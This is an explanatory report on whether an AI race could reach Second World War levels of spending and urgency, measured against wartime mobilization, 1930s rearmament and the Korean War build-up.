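# Whether an AI Race Could Reach Wartime Levels of Urgency and Spending

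## What wartime spending and urgency mean

In the Second World War the great powers put 40 percent or more of their national output into fighting. They did this through mobilization, which means moving labour, materials and money from ordinary uses to one overriding goal. Companies and governments are now also spending heavily as they compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American investment in data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, reached a record in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years*. Could an AI race draw in resources on the scale of a world war, and with the same urgency, while the countries in it stay at peace?

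An AI race could reach wartime levels of urgency and spending by three proposed routes. The first is commercial competition. If company leaders believe that the first or best competitor will capture most of the profit or power, known as a winner-take-all expectation, each has a reason to spend almost any sum rather than come second. The second is rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. The likely trigger is a threat shock, a sudden event that makes leaders or the public believe a rival endangers them. Governments can respond with taxes, rationing and conscription, powers that companies lack. The third is AI-run decision-making, in which people let AI systems make investment choices and direct factories and robots to build more factories and robots, ever faster. This hypothesised feedback loop is called an industrial explosion, and it has no precedent. The routes could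 also combine, for instance if an alarmed government guaranteed the debts of AI companies.

### Measuring the share of output

This report measures spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of a country's production in a given period (CME Group, 2025). The GDP share is yearly spending on a purpose divided by that year's GDP. Older sources use gross national product (GNP) or national income, which differ slightly in what they count. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which spending to include and which measure of output to divide it by.

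Wartime spending can be measured as a gross total or as the increase over normal. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) gives both for each American war. In 1952, the peak year of the Korean War, total defence spending was 13.2 percent of GDP, but the war itself accounted for only 4.2 percent. The government was also building up forces elsewhere in the world, so the researchers drew a trend line from average spending in the three years before the war to average spending in the three years after it, and counted only spending above that line. For the Second World War they compared wartime outlays with the average of the three preceding years, and the two measures are close, at 37.5 percent gross and 35.8 percent as an increase. The same choice arises with AI, because the big cloud companies were buying servers long before the present race began. Gross spending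 is the fairer comparison with a wartime peak, while the increase is a better guide to how much the economy has had to rearrange.

The choice of denominator can mislead just as badly. American war outlays in 1944 were 41.9 percent of GNP but 54 percent of net national product, a smaller total that leaves out the wear on buildings and machines and, in this case, indirect taxes. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) gives both figures in correcting an earlier claim that Britain had committed 64 percent of its income to the war, against an American maximum of 42 percent. That claim compared a British net figure with an American gross one, and also counted repayments of pre-war defence loans as British military spending. Prices matter too, though less here. At constant 1939 prices, the American share for 1944 falls to 39.9 percent. Prices could matter more for AI, because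 if a shortage doubled the price of chips, buying the same number of chips would take twice the share of GDP.

A country's war spending can be measured by the resources it used or by those it financed. Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its allies with war goods and counted them as American defence spending, and the recipients counted them again as their own. Harrison found that the resources each country used for the war, whatever their origin, peaked at 57 percent of net product in Britain and 47 percent in the United States. The resources each country financed from its own output peaked at 47 percent in Britain and 54 percent in the United States. Adding up AI spending could involve similar double counting. When an AI company rents computing power from a cloud company, it is paying for servers that the cloud company has already recorded as capital expenditure (capex), meaning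 spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power plants.

AI investment can add less to GDP than the amount spent, because some of the money buys imported equipment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". If a company spends 100 on a data centre and 60 of that goes on servers from abroad, investment rises by 100, net exports fall by 60, and GDP rises by only 40. AI investment could therefore equal 2 percent of GDP while adding much less than 2 percent to it.

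The percentage also depends on which economy the spending is compared with. If a country produces a quarter of the world's output, spending equal to 8 percent of its GDP is 2 percent of the world's. American companies also build data centres abroad, so dividing their worldwide spending by American GDP alone overstates how much of the American economy it takes up.

A country can invest heavily without mobilizing for a single goal. *Size and Scope of the Financial Task* (Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer, 1942) estimated that Americans spent about 23 percent of gross output on capital goods of all kinds between 1921 and 1938, including repairs and replacements. That money went into houses, offices, railways and thousands of unrelated projects. A comparison with wartime spending should therefore use the share of output that goes to one goal.

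### Where the resources come from

National accountants split output by who buys it:

Y = C + I + G + NX

In the equation Y = C + I + G + NX, Y is GDP, C is household consumption, I is investment (including changes in stocks of goods), G is government purchases, and NX is net exports (exports minus imports). The equation is true by definition because somebody must buy or store everything a country makes.

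A surge of spending on one goal enters under I if companies pay for it and under G if the state does. Call it S, and write I′ and G′ for all other investment and public spending. Then

Y = C + I′ + G′ + S + NX

Now compare the economy before and after the surge, with Δ for the change in each item, and solve for S:

ΔS = ΔY − ΔC − (ΔI′ + ΔG′) − ΔNX

The terms on the right are the only possible sources. The country can produce more (Y rises). Households can consume less (C falls). Companies and governments can cancel other projects or put off replacing worn-out equipment (I′ and G′ fall). Or the country can import more relative to what it exports (NX falls), which it must finance by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets, unless the goods arrive as aid, as they did under Lend-Lease.

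If an economy with an output of 100 needs 40 for a new goal, the hardship this causes depends on where the 40 comes from.

| | Before | With idle capacity and foreign lenders | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (C) | 65 | 60 | 40 |
| Other investment and public spending (I′ + G′) | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| The goal (S) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Net exports (NX) | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Output (Y) | 100 | 118 | 100 |

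Households give up 5 in the middle column, about a thirteenth of what they had, and 25 in the right-hand column, well over a third. The GDP share also differs, since 40 out of 118 is 34 percent. An economy that grows during its surge therefore needs more than 40 to reach a 40 percent share.

In *How to Pay for the War*, the British economist Keynes (1940) made nearly the same calculation for Britain at the start of the war. He put pre-war output at about £4,850 million a year and assumed that the government would need another £1,850 million a year, or 38 percent of pre-war output. He expected £825 million to come from higher output, as unemployed people found work and everyone else worked longer. Another £450 million would come from not replacing worn-out capital and cancelling investment, and £350 million from gold, foreign assets and loans from abroad. That left £225 million for households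 to give up. He thought his estimate of the increase in output was optimistic and admitted that much of the rest was guesswork.

He worried that people would earn £825 million more for producing the extra output while the shops held less for them to buy. "In war time the size of the cake is fixed," he wrote, referring to the goods available to civilians. Unless the state took the surplus money out of circulation through taxes or compulsory saving, prices would rise or shelves would empty. *The Role of Finance* (Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer, 1942) makes the general point that a citizen who buys a war bond helps only by spending less on something else, because this frees workers and materials. Taxes, bonds and new money affect who has to consume less, but they do not increase what the country can make, whether tanks or data centres.

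Idle capacity mattered a great deal. Harrison estimates that growth in output covered about two-thirds of the increase in American war outlays and just over half of Britain's, whereas Soviet output fell by more than two-fifths between 1940 and 1942 and civilians had to absorb the difference. But even a slack economy runs into shortages early, because resources cannot move quickly from one industry to another. Crum and colleagues noted that competition for some steels, machine tools and skilled toolmakers was already conspicuous in the United States before the end of 1940, long before full employment. Resources from abroad can help individual countries but cancel out for the world as a whole, so a race that strained every large economy at once could not draw on them.

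The three routes depend on different terms of the equation. Companies can outbid other investors and attract foreign money, but unlike governments, they have no direct way to make households consume less. The industrial explosion is mostly a claim that AI-directed production would raise output (Y) so fast that a huge share of it could go to one goal without making anyone poorer.

### Urgency is a separate question

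Urgency is how far a goal takes priority over cost, procedure and other goals. It often accompanies high spending, but either can occur without the other. A government could give one AI laboratory priority access to chips, electricity and building permits while spending only 0.1 percent of GDP on it. Conversely, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States spent 4.3 percent of GDP on defence in 2008, of which its wars accounted for only 1.2 percentage points. Most of the rest was the ordinary cost of maintaining standing forces.

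Britain rearmed without urgency in the 1930s. Until March 1938 the government kept to a rule that defence work should not impede normal trade, and in that year defence took about 7 percent of national income. In the United States, urgency came well before the spending. President Roosevelt launched a defence programme in May 1940, and Crum and colleagues describe it as a crisis effort from the outset. In the fiscal year 1941 the government committed $27 billion but paid out only $6 billion, because engineers had to design the weapons, officials had to write the contracts, and manufacturers had to build the plants. By May 1942 Congress had authorized $165 billion, and the government had paid out less than a fifth of that since the programme began. Headline announcements about AI often add up several years of promises, so they may be decent evidence of urgency but are poor evidence of yearly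 spending.

Spending and urgency do not always rise together, even at the height of a war. The United States put a larger share of its output into the war than Britain did, yet, as Harrison points out, it was the only major Ally that never directed industrial workers to particular jobs. Britain's government rationed labour centrally. The American economy could expand to meet the demands of the war, so its government had less need to override people's choices.

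Spending totals do not show how urgent a project is. Better signs are whether the favoured project gets scarce materials first, whether buyers promise to cover a supplier's costs however high, and whether officials suspend rules they would normally enforce. An AI race might plausibly show all of these and still cost a small fraction of what a world war did.

### Five questions for every case

The cases range from wars and crash programmes (state projects that put speed before cost) to investment booms. They differ in almost every respect, but the same five questions apply to each.

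- What set it off? A threat shock, a hope of profit and a slow build-up of rivalry are different triggers, and an AI race may not be able to supply all of them.
- How large a GDP share did it take at its peak? This is the direct test against the 40 percent of the Second World War, subject to the choices of measurement above.
- How fast did it grow? American military outlays went from $1.8 billion in the fiscal year 1940 to about $26 billion in 1942, roughly a fourteenfold rise in two years. A boom that takes ten years to reach its peak gives households, lenders and suppliers far more time to adapt.
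- Who paid? In terms of the identity, this means finding which of the four sources gave way, and whether people consented, lent in the hope of a return or had no choice.
- What ended it? Victory, exhaustion, a collapse in expected profits and a loss of political interest are all possible endings. Some of them would stop an AI race long before it reached a wartime share.

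## The Second World War: how 40 percent of GDP was reached

Countries spent very different shares of their output on the war, and reached those shares at different speeds. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the great powers' military spending with their national incomes year by year.

| Military spending, % of national income | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Largest two-year rise, in points |
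|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 31–32 (1941–43) |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 38 (1939–41) |
| USSR | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 44 (1940–42) |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – | 29 (1939–41) |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 43 (1942–44) |

The rows use slightly different measures. Harrison divides British spending by a net total, which makes Britain's share look larger relative to America's. The Soviet row uses constant pre-war prices because weapons became cheaper and food more expensive during the war, so current prices would substantially understate the burden.

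Other measures give quite different peaks. Harrison's 1988 article, which used net product throughout, put both Germany and the USSR at 76 percent in 1943, including resources from abroad. Germany financed only about 60 percent from its own output and took much of the rest from the countries it had conquered. Tassava's history of the American war economy uses federal budget figures, which peak at 37.5 percent of GDP in 1945. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of World War II* (2020) quotes the economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison as saying that the major economies mobilized 50 to 70 percent of national income, compared with 30 to 60 percent in the First World War. The United States reaches the 50 to 70 percent range only on a net measure. So "40 percent" is about right for the United States as a share of gross output, but too low for the other countries in the table.

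Soviet output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 on Harrison's later estimates (his 1988 article showed a larger fall), while real military spending more than doubled. If output had stayed at its 1940 level, the same spending would have been about 40 percent of output instead of 61, so nearly half of the 44-point rise in military spending's share came from the economy shrinking. Britain and the United States shifted to military spending while their output was growing, so they are better evidence of how fast a government can redirect an economy. According to the Economics Observatory, a British economics website, government spending across the major powers rose by an average of 15 percent of GDP in the first full year of war.

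### From the fall of France to demobilization

Germany attacked France in May 1940, and France surrendered in June. Roosevelt's defence programme began that same May and increased munitions output well before the United States entered the war. Harrison's 1988 article reproduces Raymond Goldsmith's estimates of each country's munitions output at 1944 American prices. Goldsmith had worked on planning at the US War Production Board. American output averaged $0.3 billion a year in the late 1930s, then rose to $1.5 billion in 1940 and $4.5 billion in 1941, when it was three-quarters of Germany's.

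Some of this began before the fall of France. The government had set up a Maritime Commission in 1936 to revive merchant shipbuilding, and Tassava counts 106 ships from its yards between 1938 and 1940, compared with 71 from the entire industry between 1930 and 1936. But the military share of output was only 2 percent in 1940. It rose to 11 percent in 1941, even though Japan did not attack Pearl Harbor until 7 December.

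How much of the mobilization had happened by then depends on the measure. In 1941 the military share of GDP was about a quarter of its peak. More than a third of the growth in output between 1939 and 1944 had occurred, and unemployment had fallen by about a third from its 1940 level. But munitions output was only about a ninth of its 1944 level.

Munitions production lagged partly because of commercial rivalry. Companies expected to make their money from civilian sales, and many executives resisted converting their factories because they feared losing customers to competitors who kept making civilian goods. In 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed that the big carmakers switch to making aircraft. The companies and many federal officials rejected the plan.

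Pearl Harbor ended most of that resistance. The carmakers converted fully in 1942 but began contributing substantially to aircraft production only in 1943. Munitions output rose to $20 billion in 1942 and $38 billion in 1943, and the military share of GDP rose from 11 percent to 31 and then 42 percent. Much of the 1942 increase probably came from contracts and plants that predated the attack, because a factory begun after it could not have been built and equipped in time. Nobody can say where the share would have levelled off if Japan had not attacked. But the fall of France coincided with a rise from 2 to 11 percent while the country was still formally at peace, which is the closest example in this war of a threat shock working by itself.

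By the middle of 1942 the government had issued war contracts worth more than the whole of the previous year's GNP. The army and navy wanted more than factories could deliver, which led late that year to the "feasibility dispute" with Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board. Nelson argued that an all-out effort in 1943 would damage the country's ability to keep producing afterwards, and he persuaded the services to cut their demands. The Board also began allocating steel, aluminium and copper directly to industrial users. Even the United States ran into a physical limit on production, and its war spending settled at a little over 40 percent of GDP.

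After victory ended the mobilization, defence spending fell as a share of GDP faster than it had risen. According to Tassava's figures, it was 37.5 percent in 1945, 19.2 percent in 1946, 5.5 percent in 1947 and 3.5 percent in 1948. Many Americans had feared that the depression would return, but it did not.

### What made the American share possible

America's biggest advantage was its supply of unemployed workers. In 1940 about 8.1 million Americans, 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force, had no regular job. Excluding people on government work-relief schemes, the figure was 5.3 million that summer, and it fell to 670,000 by 1944. War work and the armed forces also drew in 3.25 million young people who came of age after Pearl Harbor and about 3.5 million women who would not otherwise have looked for jobs. The average week in manufacturing rose from 38 to 45 hours. By Harrison's count,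 the share of the working population in uniform or in war-related industry rose from 9 percent in 1940 to 35 percent in 1943, compared with 45 percent in Britain.

The United States also had idle factories. Harrison thinks it had far more unused capacity in 1938 than any of the other powers, and its steel output doubled between 1939 and 1943. The government financed about two-thirds of the investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between mid-1940 and mid-1945, and offered tax concessions on much of the rest. Shareholders do not seem to have expected large gains, since share prices fell by 28 percent between 1939 and 1942 even as after-tax profits doubled.

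The money came from taxes and borrowing in nearly equal parts. Tassava puts the cost of the war at $304 billion (the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion). Taxes covered $136.8 billion of the total, or 45 percent. The number of people paying federal income tax rose from 4 million before the war to 43 million by 1945, with employers deducting the tax from their pay. Federal revenue rose from about 8 percent of GDP to more than 20 percent. The Treasury raised the rest by selling bonds, which some 85 million Americans had bought by 1946, often through payroll deductions.

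People still had more money than there were goods to spend it on, the problem Keynes had worried about in Britain. The government froze most prices at their March 1942 levels, limited wage increases and rationed goods such as meat, petrol and tyres. It also stopped production of new civilian cars, which freed steel, factory space and skilled workers. Cars were one of the main things newly prosperous families would have spent their wages on, so stopping production also made it easier for them to save in war bonds. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 10.3 percent in the six months before April 1942, 3.5 percent from then until June 1946, and 28 percent in the following six months, as controls were coming off. The controls had evidently held back a good deal of inflation, which matters for judging how well people lived.

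### Splitting the bill among the four sources

Harrison's estimates of output and the military share show roughly how much of the American war effort came from economic growth. At 1990 prices, GDP rose from $869 billion in 1939 to $1,499 billion in 1944, an increase of $630 billion. Military spending rose by about $665 billion, from almost nothing to 45 percent of output at constant prices. Growth therefore covered about 95 percent of the increase in military spending. Harrison's 1988 estimate was lower, at two-thirds, because he measured military spending against net product and used an older series in which output grew by half instead of nearly three-quarters.

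The starting year makes a big difference, however, because by 1941 the economy had already used up part of its slack. Between 1941 and 1943 military spending rose by about $480 billion and GDP by $305 billion, a gap of about $175 billion.

| Source | United States, 1941 to 1943 |
|---|---|
| Higher output | Covered about 63 percent of the rise in military spending |
| Lower household consumption | Nothing in the official statistics, which show a rise of nearly 2 percent |
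| Less other investment and public spending | Covered roughly the remaining 37 percent; real private investment fell by 64 percent |
| Net imports | Nothing; net exports rose to 6 percent of national income |

The United States provided the foreign supply that other countries drew on. Lend-Lease came to as much as 6 percent of American national income, and the rest of the country's trade was close to balance. The government also cut other public spending, closing the Works Progress Administration and other employment schemes of the 1930s or shrinking them to almost nothing.

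The cut in investment was severe but easy to bear for a few years, because families could stay in old houses and railways could keep running old wagons. Countries cannot put off investment indefinitely, and American war spending stayed at its peak for only about two years.

### Did Americans live better during the war?

The table depends on the official figure for consumption, which economists dispute. In the conventional account, the United States produced more weapons and more consumer goods at the same time. The evidence for this is fairly strong at first sight. Unemployment almost disappeared, manufacturing workers' real earnings rose by about a quarter between 1940 and 1945, and department stores sold more in November 1944 than in any earlier month on record. Harrison accepts this view and writes that American household consumption kept rising.

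The economist Robert Higgs objected in 1992 that the official statistics hide a fall in consumption. They show total real consumption rising by only 4 or 5 percent between 1941 and 1944, barely faster than the population. Statisticians calculate real consumption by dividing spending by a price index. If shops sold worse goods at the controlled price, or illegally charged more, the official index was too low and real consumption looks too high. Using an alternative index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, Higgs found that consumption per person fell by about 6 percent between 1941 and 1943, had still not recovered in 1945, and rose by 18 percent in 1946.

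He also described hardships that price indexes don't measure. Nobody could buy a new car, and millions of people moved to crowded towns near the war plants, queued for rationed goods and worked night shifts. The rate of disabling injuries in manufacturing rose by more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943. He thought the fall in unemployment was little evidence of prosperity, because the government had put the equivalent of 22 percent of the pre-war labour force into the armed forces, mostly as conscripts.

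The calculation has two weak points. First, the Friedman–Schwartz index covers the whole economy, not just consumer goods. Higgs replied that munitions prices rose less than civilian prices, so the correction was if anything too small, but other economists who corrected the official index found smaller errors, about 2 percent in 1943 and 5 percent in 1944. Second, consumption per head counts soldiers in the population, although the military budget paid for most of what they ate and wore. The civilian population fell by nearly 5 million, about 4 percent, between 1941 and 1944. Dividing the official total by civilians alone gives an increase of about 9 percent, and the various price corrections then remove 5 to 8 percentage points of that. On balance, the average civilian probably consumed about as much in 1944 as in 1941, and worked longer for it. Higgs had reason to find it unsettling to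 call a rise in consumption per civilian an improvement when it came from sending millions of other consumers to the army.

His argument also affects estimates of the size of the economy, because somebody has to decide what a bomber is worth when the government is the only buyer. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, thought that the official figures overpriced some weapons. His own revised series, which also left out soldiers' pay and keep, shows output growing by 36 percent between 1939 and 1944, about half the growth in Harrison's figures. With growth that slow, the 95 percent figure above would be much lower. It is safer to say that Americans paid for the war mostly by working more and investing less, and that any fall in consumption was small.

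### Britain, where the cut was plain

Nobody disputes that British consumption fell. Broadberry and Howlett (2014), in *Lessons Learned?*, report that household consumption fell from 78.8 percent of GDP in 1938 to 51.9 percent in 1943, while output rose by 27 percent. Together, these figures imply that real consumption fell by about 16 percent, assuming that consumer prices rose about as fast as other prices, which Harrison says they did in wartime Britain. During the First World War, the consumption share never fell below 60.2 percent.

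Britain imported 70 percent of its food before the war, and what people ate changed drastically. Between 1939 and 1942 imports of butter fell by 69 percent and sugar by two-thirds. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow crops that feed more people per acre. By 1943 they were harvesting almost twice as many potatoes as in 1939 and producing 36 percent less meat. The government had prepared by studying its mistakes in the First World War, when it had introduced controls piecemeal, and it had 50 million ration books ready when it declared war in September 1939.

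Even so, British household consumption would have fallen further without help from abroad. Net imports were worth 17 percent of national income in 1940 and around 10 percent from 1942, much of that through Lend-Lease. Over the whole war they exceeded a year of pre-war national income. Britain also had unemployed workers in 1938, but it had far less slack than the United States, and its military share passed 40 percent in 1940, before output had grown much, so British households had to give up more than American ones.

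Britain also faced a limit. Harrison suggests that the country could sustain at most about one soldier for every three workers, one in the defence industries and two producing food, clothing and other necessities. Recruiting beyond that would have left soldiers without weapons or workers without food. In March 1941 Churchill capped the army at 2 million to prevent this.

### Did planning or nearness to the front decide the share?

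In his later work, Harrison rejects the view, once common among historians, that how heavily a country mobilized depended on how close it was to the fighting and how thoroughly its government planned the economy. He rejects both explanations because they fit the Soviet, British and American cases but break down when the comparison includes Germany, Italy and Japan. Among the first three, the USSR was the nearest to the front, the most centralized and the most heavily mobilized, and the United States came last on every count.

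Italy is the clearest counterexample to the idea that countries closer to the fighting spent more. The Allies invaded it in 1943, but its military share of GDP never rose above 23 percent and was falling by then. The American buildup also counts against a simple effect of distance. With an ocean on either side, the United States raised its share by 31 percentage points in two years, slightly more than Germany did in its fastest two years.

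Japan's economic planning was heavily centralized, but the country devoted a very high share of GDP to the war only in 1944, just before it collapsed. The USSR reached its highest share in 1942, when Harrison describes its administration as a shambles. Officials there concentrated on weapons by emergency decree and neglected the rest of the economy. In the United States, war production increased hugely in the first year after Pearl Harbor with almost no regulation. Agencies competed for factories and materials, and took eighteen months to settle who was responsible for what.

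Harrison's own explanation is that a country under great strain has to keep food reaching the factory towns, and fuel and materials reaching the factories. Italy and Japan failed to do this because they depended on imports, which the Allies cut off. Rich countries generally find it easier. *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) explains why poor countries struggled in the First World War. Their factories switched to making weapons and had little left to sell to farmers, who then saw no reason to sell their grain. The Soviet state was also poor, but it avoided this problem partly by taking food from the farms whether or not the farmers wanted to sell.

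The finding holds up, but only in a fairly weak form. If we exclude Italy and Japan because blockade crippled them, Germany, the USSR, Britain and the United States again rank roughly by their distance from the main fighting. Broadberry and Harrison also found that distance mattered in the First World War, when countries outside Europe recruited a much smaller proportion of their men than those near the front, even after allowing for differences in income. So a nearby enemy probably raises the share a country is willing to commit, if its economy can stand it. Planning seems to matter more for holding a high share than for reaching one. The Soviet effort of 1942 left the country so short of steel, coal and electricity that Harrison doubts it could have lasted another year. The USSR could keep devoting more than half of its output to the war only after officials had restored some order.

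Six countries are too few to separate all these influences, and every one of them was fighting when its share peaked. Japan spent 22 percent in 1939 and 1940, before it entered the general war, but it was already fighting China. Apart from Japan's, the highest share in the table for a country not yet in the general war is the Soviet Union's 17 percent in 1940.

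## Rearmament short of general war: Germany in the 1930s and the Cold War

Before the war, Germany spent a larger share of its national income on arms than any other great power still at peace. Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, give the historian Richard Overy's estimate that military spending took about 19 percent of German national income in 1938–39, slightly more than the 17 percent the Soviet Union reached in 1940. By comparison, Tooze notes in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?* that the great powers rarely spent more than 3 to 5 percent of GDP before 1914, even while building fleets of battleships and keeping hundreds of thousands of men under arms.

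### Germany before September 1939

| Military spending, % of German GNP | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary research service | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| Alternative series | 3 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The first row comes from *Entwicklung der Militärausgaben in Deutschland von 1925 bis 1944* (2017), a report by the German parliament's research service. It shows spending almost doubling as a share of output in 1938. The second row, from a series that historians often use, shows a steadier climb. The 1936 gap between them is about 4.5 billion marks, close to the usual estimate of the hidden credit the government raised that year. So the first row probably leaves out the hidden credit, and the sudden jump in 1938 is partly an effect of the accounting.

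Harrison puts the share for 1939 at nearly a quarter, but Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, so his figure includes four months of war. By Overy's figures, military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938–39 to 38 billion in 1939–40. The best estimate for peacetime is therefore 17 to 19 percent. This excludes some large preparations for war, such as synthetic oil plants. By 1939 two-thirds of industrial investment went to war-related projects, and in May of that year 28 percent of manufacturing workers were filling orders for the armed forces.

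Germany began rearming in the 1930s without a sudden outside threat. Hitler told his cabinet in February 1933, days after taking office, that rearmament had to come first, though no neighbour was then preparing to attack. Germany also had a great deal of idle capacity, with about 6 million people out of work. Between 1933 and 1938, GNP rose from about 59 billion marks to 105 billion, and military spending rose by about 15 billion, a third of the growth in output.

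Hjalmar Schacht, the head of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, designed a scheme to keep much of the early rearmament spending out of the budget. Pilkington (2013), in *Hjalmar Schacht, Mefo Bills and the Restoration of the German Economy 1933-1939*, describes how a shell company called Mefo paid arms manufacturers with bills, or promises to pay later, which they could exchange for cash at any German bank. Banks accepted the bills because the Reichsbank would take them in turn, and the Reichsbank could create money. History Revealed's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* puts these bills at around half of the funding for rearmament before 1936–37, but about a fifth of the total by 1939. As the economy recovered, taxes and ordinary borrowing brought in more.

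Pilkington credits the boom of the 1930s to this spending. Ritschl's *Deficit Spending in the Nazi Recovery, 1933-1938* doubts this. It finds from archival records that government deficits were too small to explain such a fast recovery, and its statistical forecasts of output give fiscal and monetary policy only a minor role. The disagreement affects estimates of how much households gave up. If rearmament created the extra output, they gave up little, but if much of the recovery would have happened anyway, they gave up the consumption it would have brought them. Ritschl's evidence points towards the second view, because he also finds that the government deliberately held back private demand to make room for arms. It had banned independent trade unions in 1933 and kept wages close to their depression levels. Most families were still better off than in 1932 because one of their members had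 found work, so the government could hold consumption down without having to cut it.

Foreign currency was harder to find. Germany had to import iron ore, rubber, oil and much of its animal feed, and had few foreign lenders. In terms of the identity, it couldn't let net exports fall, and every factory that switched from exports to weapons made imports harder to pay for. In 1934 the Reichsbank nearly ran out of reserves, and the government began to ration imports. Another shortage in 1936 forced the government to choose between importing food and importing raw materials for weapons. Hitler responded with the Four-Year Plan, under which Germany would produce more of its own raw materials, whatever they cost. Annexing Austria in March 1938 brought in gold and foreign currency, but in early 1939 the government still had to cut the armed forces' steel allocations so that industry could export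 more. When the Reichsbank's directors warned Hitler in January 1939 that his spending threatened the currency, he dismissed Schacht.

Overy argues that Hitler wanted much more military output and less consumption, but that disorganised planning and the armed forces' preference for complicated, high-quality weapons wasted much of the money. He rejects the view of economists who studied German records for the US government in 1945 and concluded that Hitler had deliberately kept rearmament small to protect living standards. Civilians had to give up more once the war began, and by 1942 consumption per head had fallen to 75 percent of its 1938 level. The peacetime share was probably close to the most Germany could manage without cutting consumption outright or plundering its neighbours.

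Britain faced the same rivalry and spent much less. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* reports that British defence spending rose from 2.8 percent of GDP in 1934–35 to 7.7 percent in 1938–39, the largest peacetime increase in British history. Tooze describes this restraint as deliberate, because British leaders counted on a sound economy and on ships and aircraft to win a long war. The strategy helped Britain in the war but failed to deter Hitler from starting it.

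### Soviet rearmament

The Soviet Union also began to rearm without an immediate threat. In 1928 its military intelligence directorate predicted that the next war would require thousands of tanks and aircraft, which Soviet industry could not make. Harrison, writing in the same collection as Overy, dates the first clear danger of war to 1937, when Japanese forces reached the border with China. By then defence spending had already risen from just over 1 percent of GNP in 1928 to 8 percent, and it reached 17 percent in 1940. The number of establishments specialising in defence research and production doubled between 1917 and 1928, again by 1935, and again by 1940.

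The 17 percent figure also understates the effort. The state's investment budget in 1939 was about as large as its defence budget, and roughly half of it went on defence plants, heavy industry, and railways and roads built mainly for military use. Counting that investment would raise the burden by about half. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, thinks the country was probably the world's biggest arms producer in the late 1930s, although it was much poorer than Germany or Britain.

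Soviet leaders could do this because they already controlled farms, factories and wages. They took food from the countryside by force, and about 2 million prisoners in labour camps did much of the construction work. The country was not entirely at peace by 1940, since it had fought Japan on the Mongolian border in 1939 and Finland that winter. But the increase took twelve years, most of them peaceful.

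### NSC-68 and the Korean War

After 1945 the United States cut its defence spending to a few percent of GDP, and President Truman meant to keep it low. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, years before most American officials had expected, and in October the Communists proclaimed victory in China's civil war. After these shocks, Truman ordered a review of strategy. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's planning staff, led the work, which in April 1950 produced a secret National Security Council paper known as NSC-68.

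NSC 68 argued that the Soviet Union was seeking to dominate Europe and Asia and that the United States needed to build up its own and its allies' forces rapidly. It put American military spending at about 6 percent of GNP and said that in an emergency the country could devote more than half its resources to defence and foreign aid. It gave no cost for the programme, though some who worked on it privately had in mind about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the existing budget. Truman asked for a cost estimate instead of approving it, and his officials went on preparing a defence budget of about $13 billion.

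North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Truman sent troops within days and adopted NSC-68 as policy in September, and Congress approved several times as much money as he had first requested. Defence outlays rose from about $14 billion in fiscal year 1950 to $53 billion in 1953, according to the US government's historical budget tables. As a share of GDP, they rose from about 5 percent to about 14 percent, the highest of the Cold War.

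The peak came during a limited war, so it is not strictly a peacetime figure. But the Congressional Research Service estimates that less than a third of defence spending in 1952 went to the war itself. The rest paid for American divisions in Europe, bombers, nuclear weapons and other parts of the build-up that Nitze had wanted and the war had made possible.

The threat shocks of 1949, the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, persuaded a group of officials to call for rearmament in NSC-68, but it took the invasion of South Korea in June 1950 to secure the money. The rise in American military spending in 1940 also followed fighting, though the United States had no part in it. Truman might have funded some of NSC-68 without the Korean War, and we can't know how much, but nothing in his plans before the invasion suggests he would have tripled the defense budget.

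The share fell after the armistice of 1953, but it took more than twenty years to return to its prewar level. It was about 10 percent for the rest of the decade, a little over 9 percent at the height of the Vietnam War in 1968 and below 5 percent by the late 1970s. President Reagan's build-up raised it to only about 6 percent in the mid-1980s. Dollar spending fell much less than the share because the economy was growing.

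### Could the United States have afforded more?

Leon Keyserling, who chaired Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, believed that the government could keep the economy growing quickly, and that the extra output could pay for both a military build-up and rising living standards. Nitze's group consulted him and adopted his reasoning. Keyserling's predecessor, Edwin Nourse, had worried far more about deficits and favoured tighter limits on defence spending.

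The Korean build-up supports Keyserling's argument, at least for 1950 to 1953. Real output grew by about 17% over those years, while defence spending rose from about 5% to about 16% of 1950 output, so growth more than covered the increase. Truman still had to raise taxes and control wages and prices, because households and companies rushed to buy goods at the start of the war and drove up prices. Civilian consumption kept rising, though by less than it could have without the build-up, since the economy would have grown anyway.

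During the Cold War, some economists went further and thought military spending cost capitalist countries nothing, because it employed people and factories that would otherwise have stood idle (Harrison 2019, *Military Keynesianism*). On this view, peace would bring a depression. The evidence for this view is poor. In research included by Broadberry and Harrison, the economist Price Fishback finds that each extra dollar of American government spending in the Second World War raised output by less than a dollar, so it displaced some private spending. The American economy also grew strongly in the 1960s, when defence took a smaller share of output than in the 1950s.

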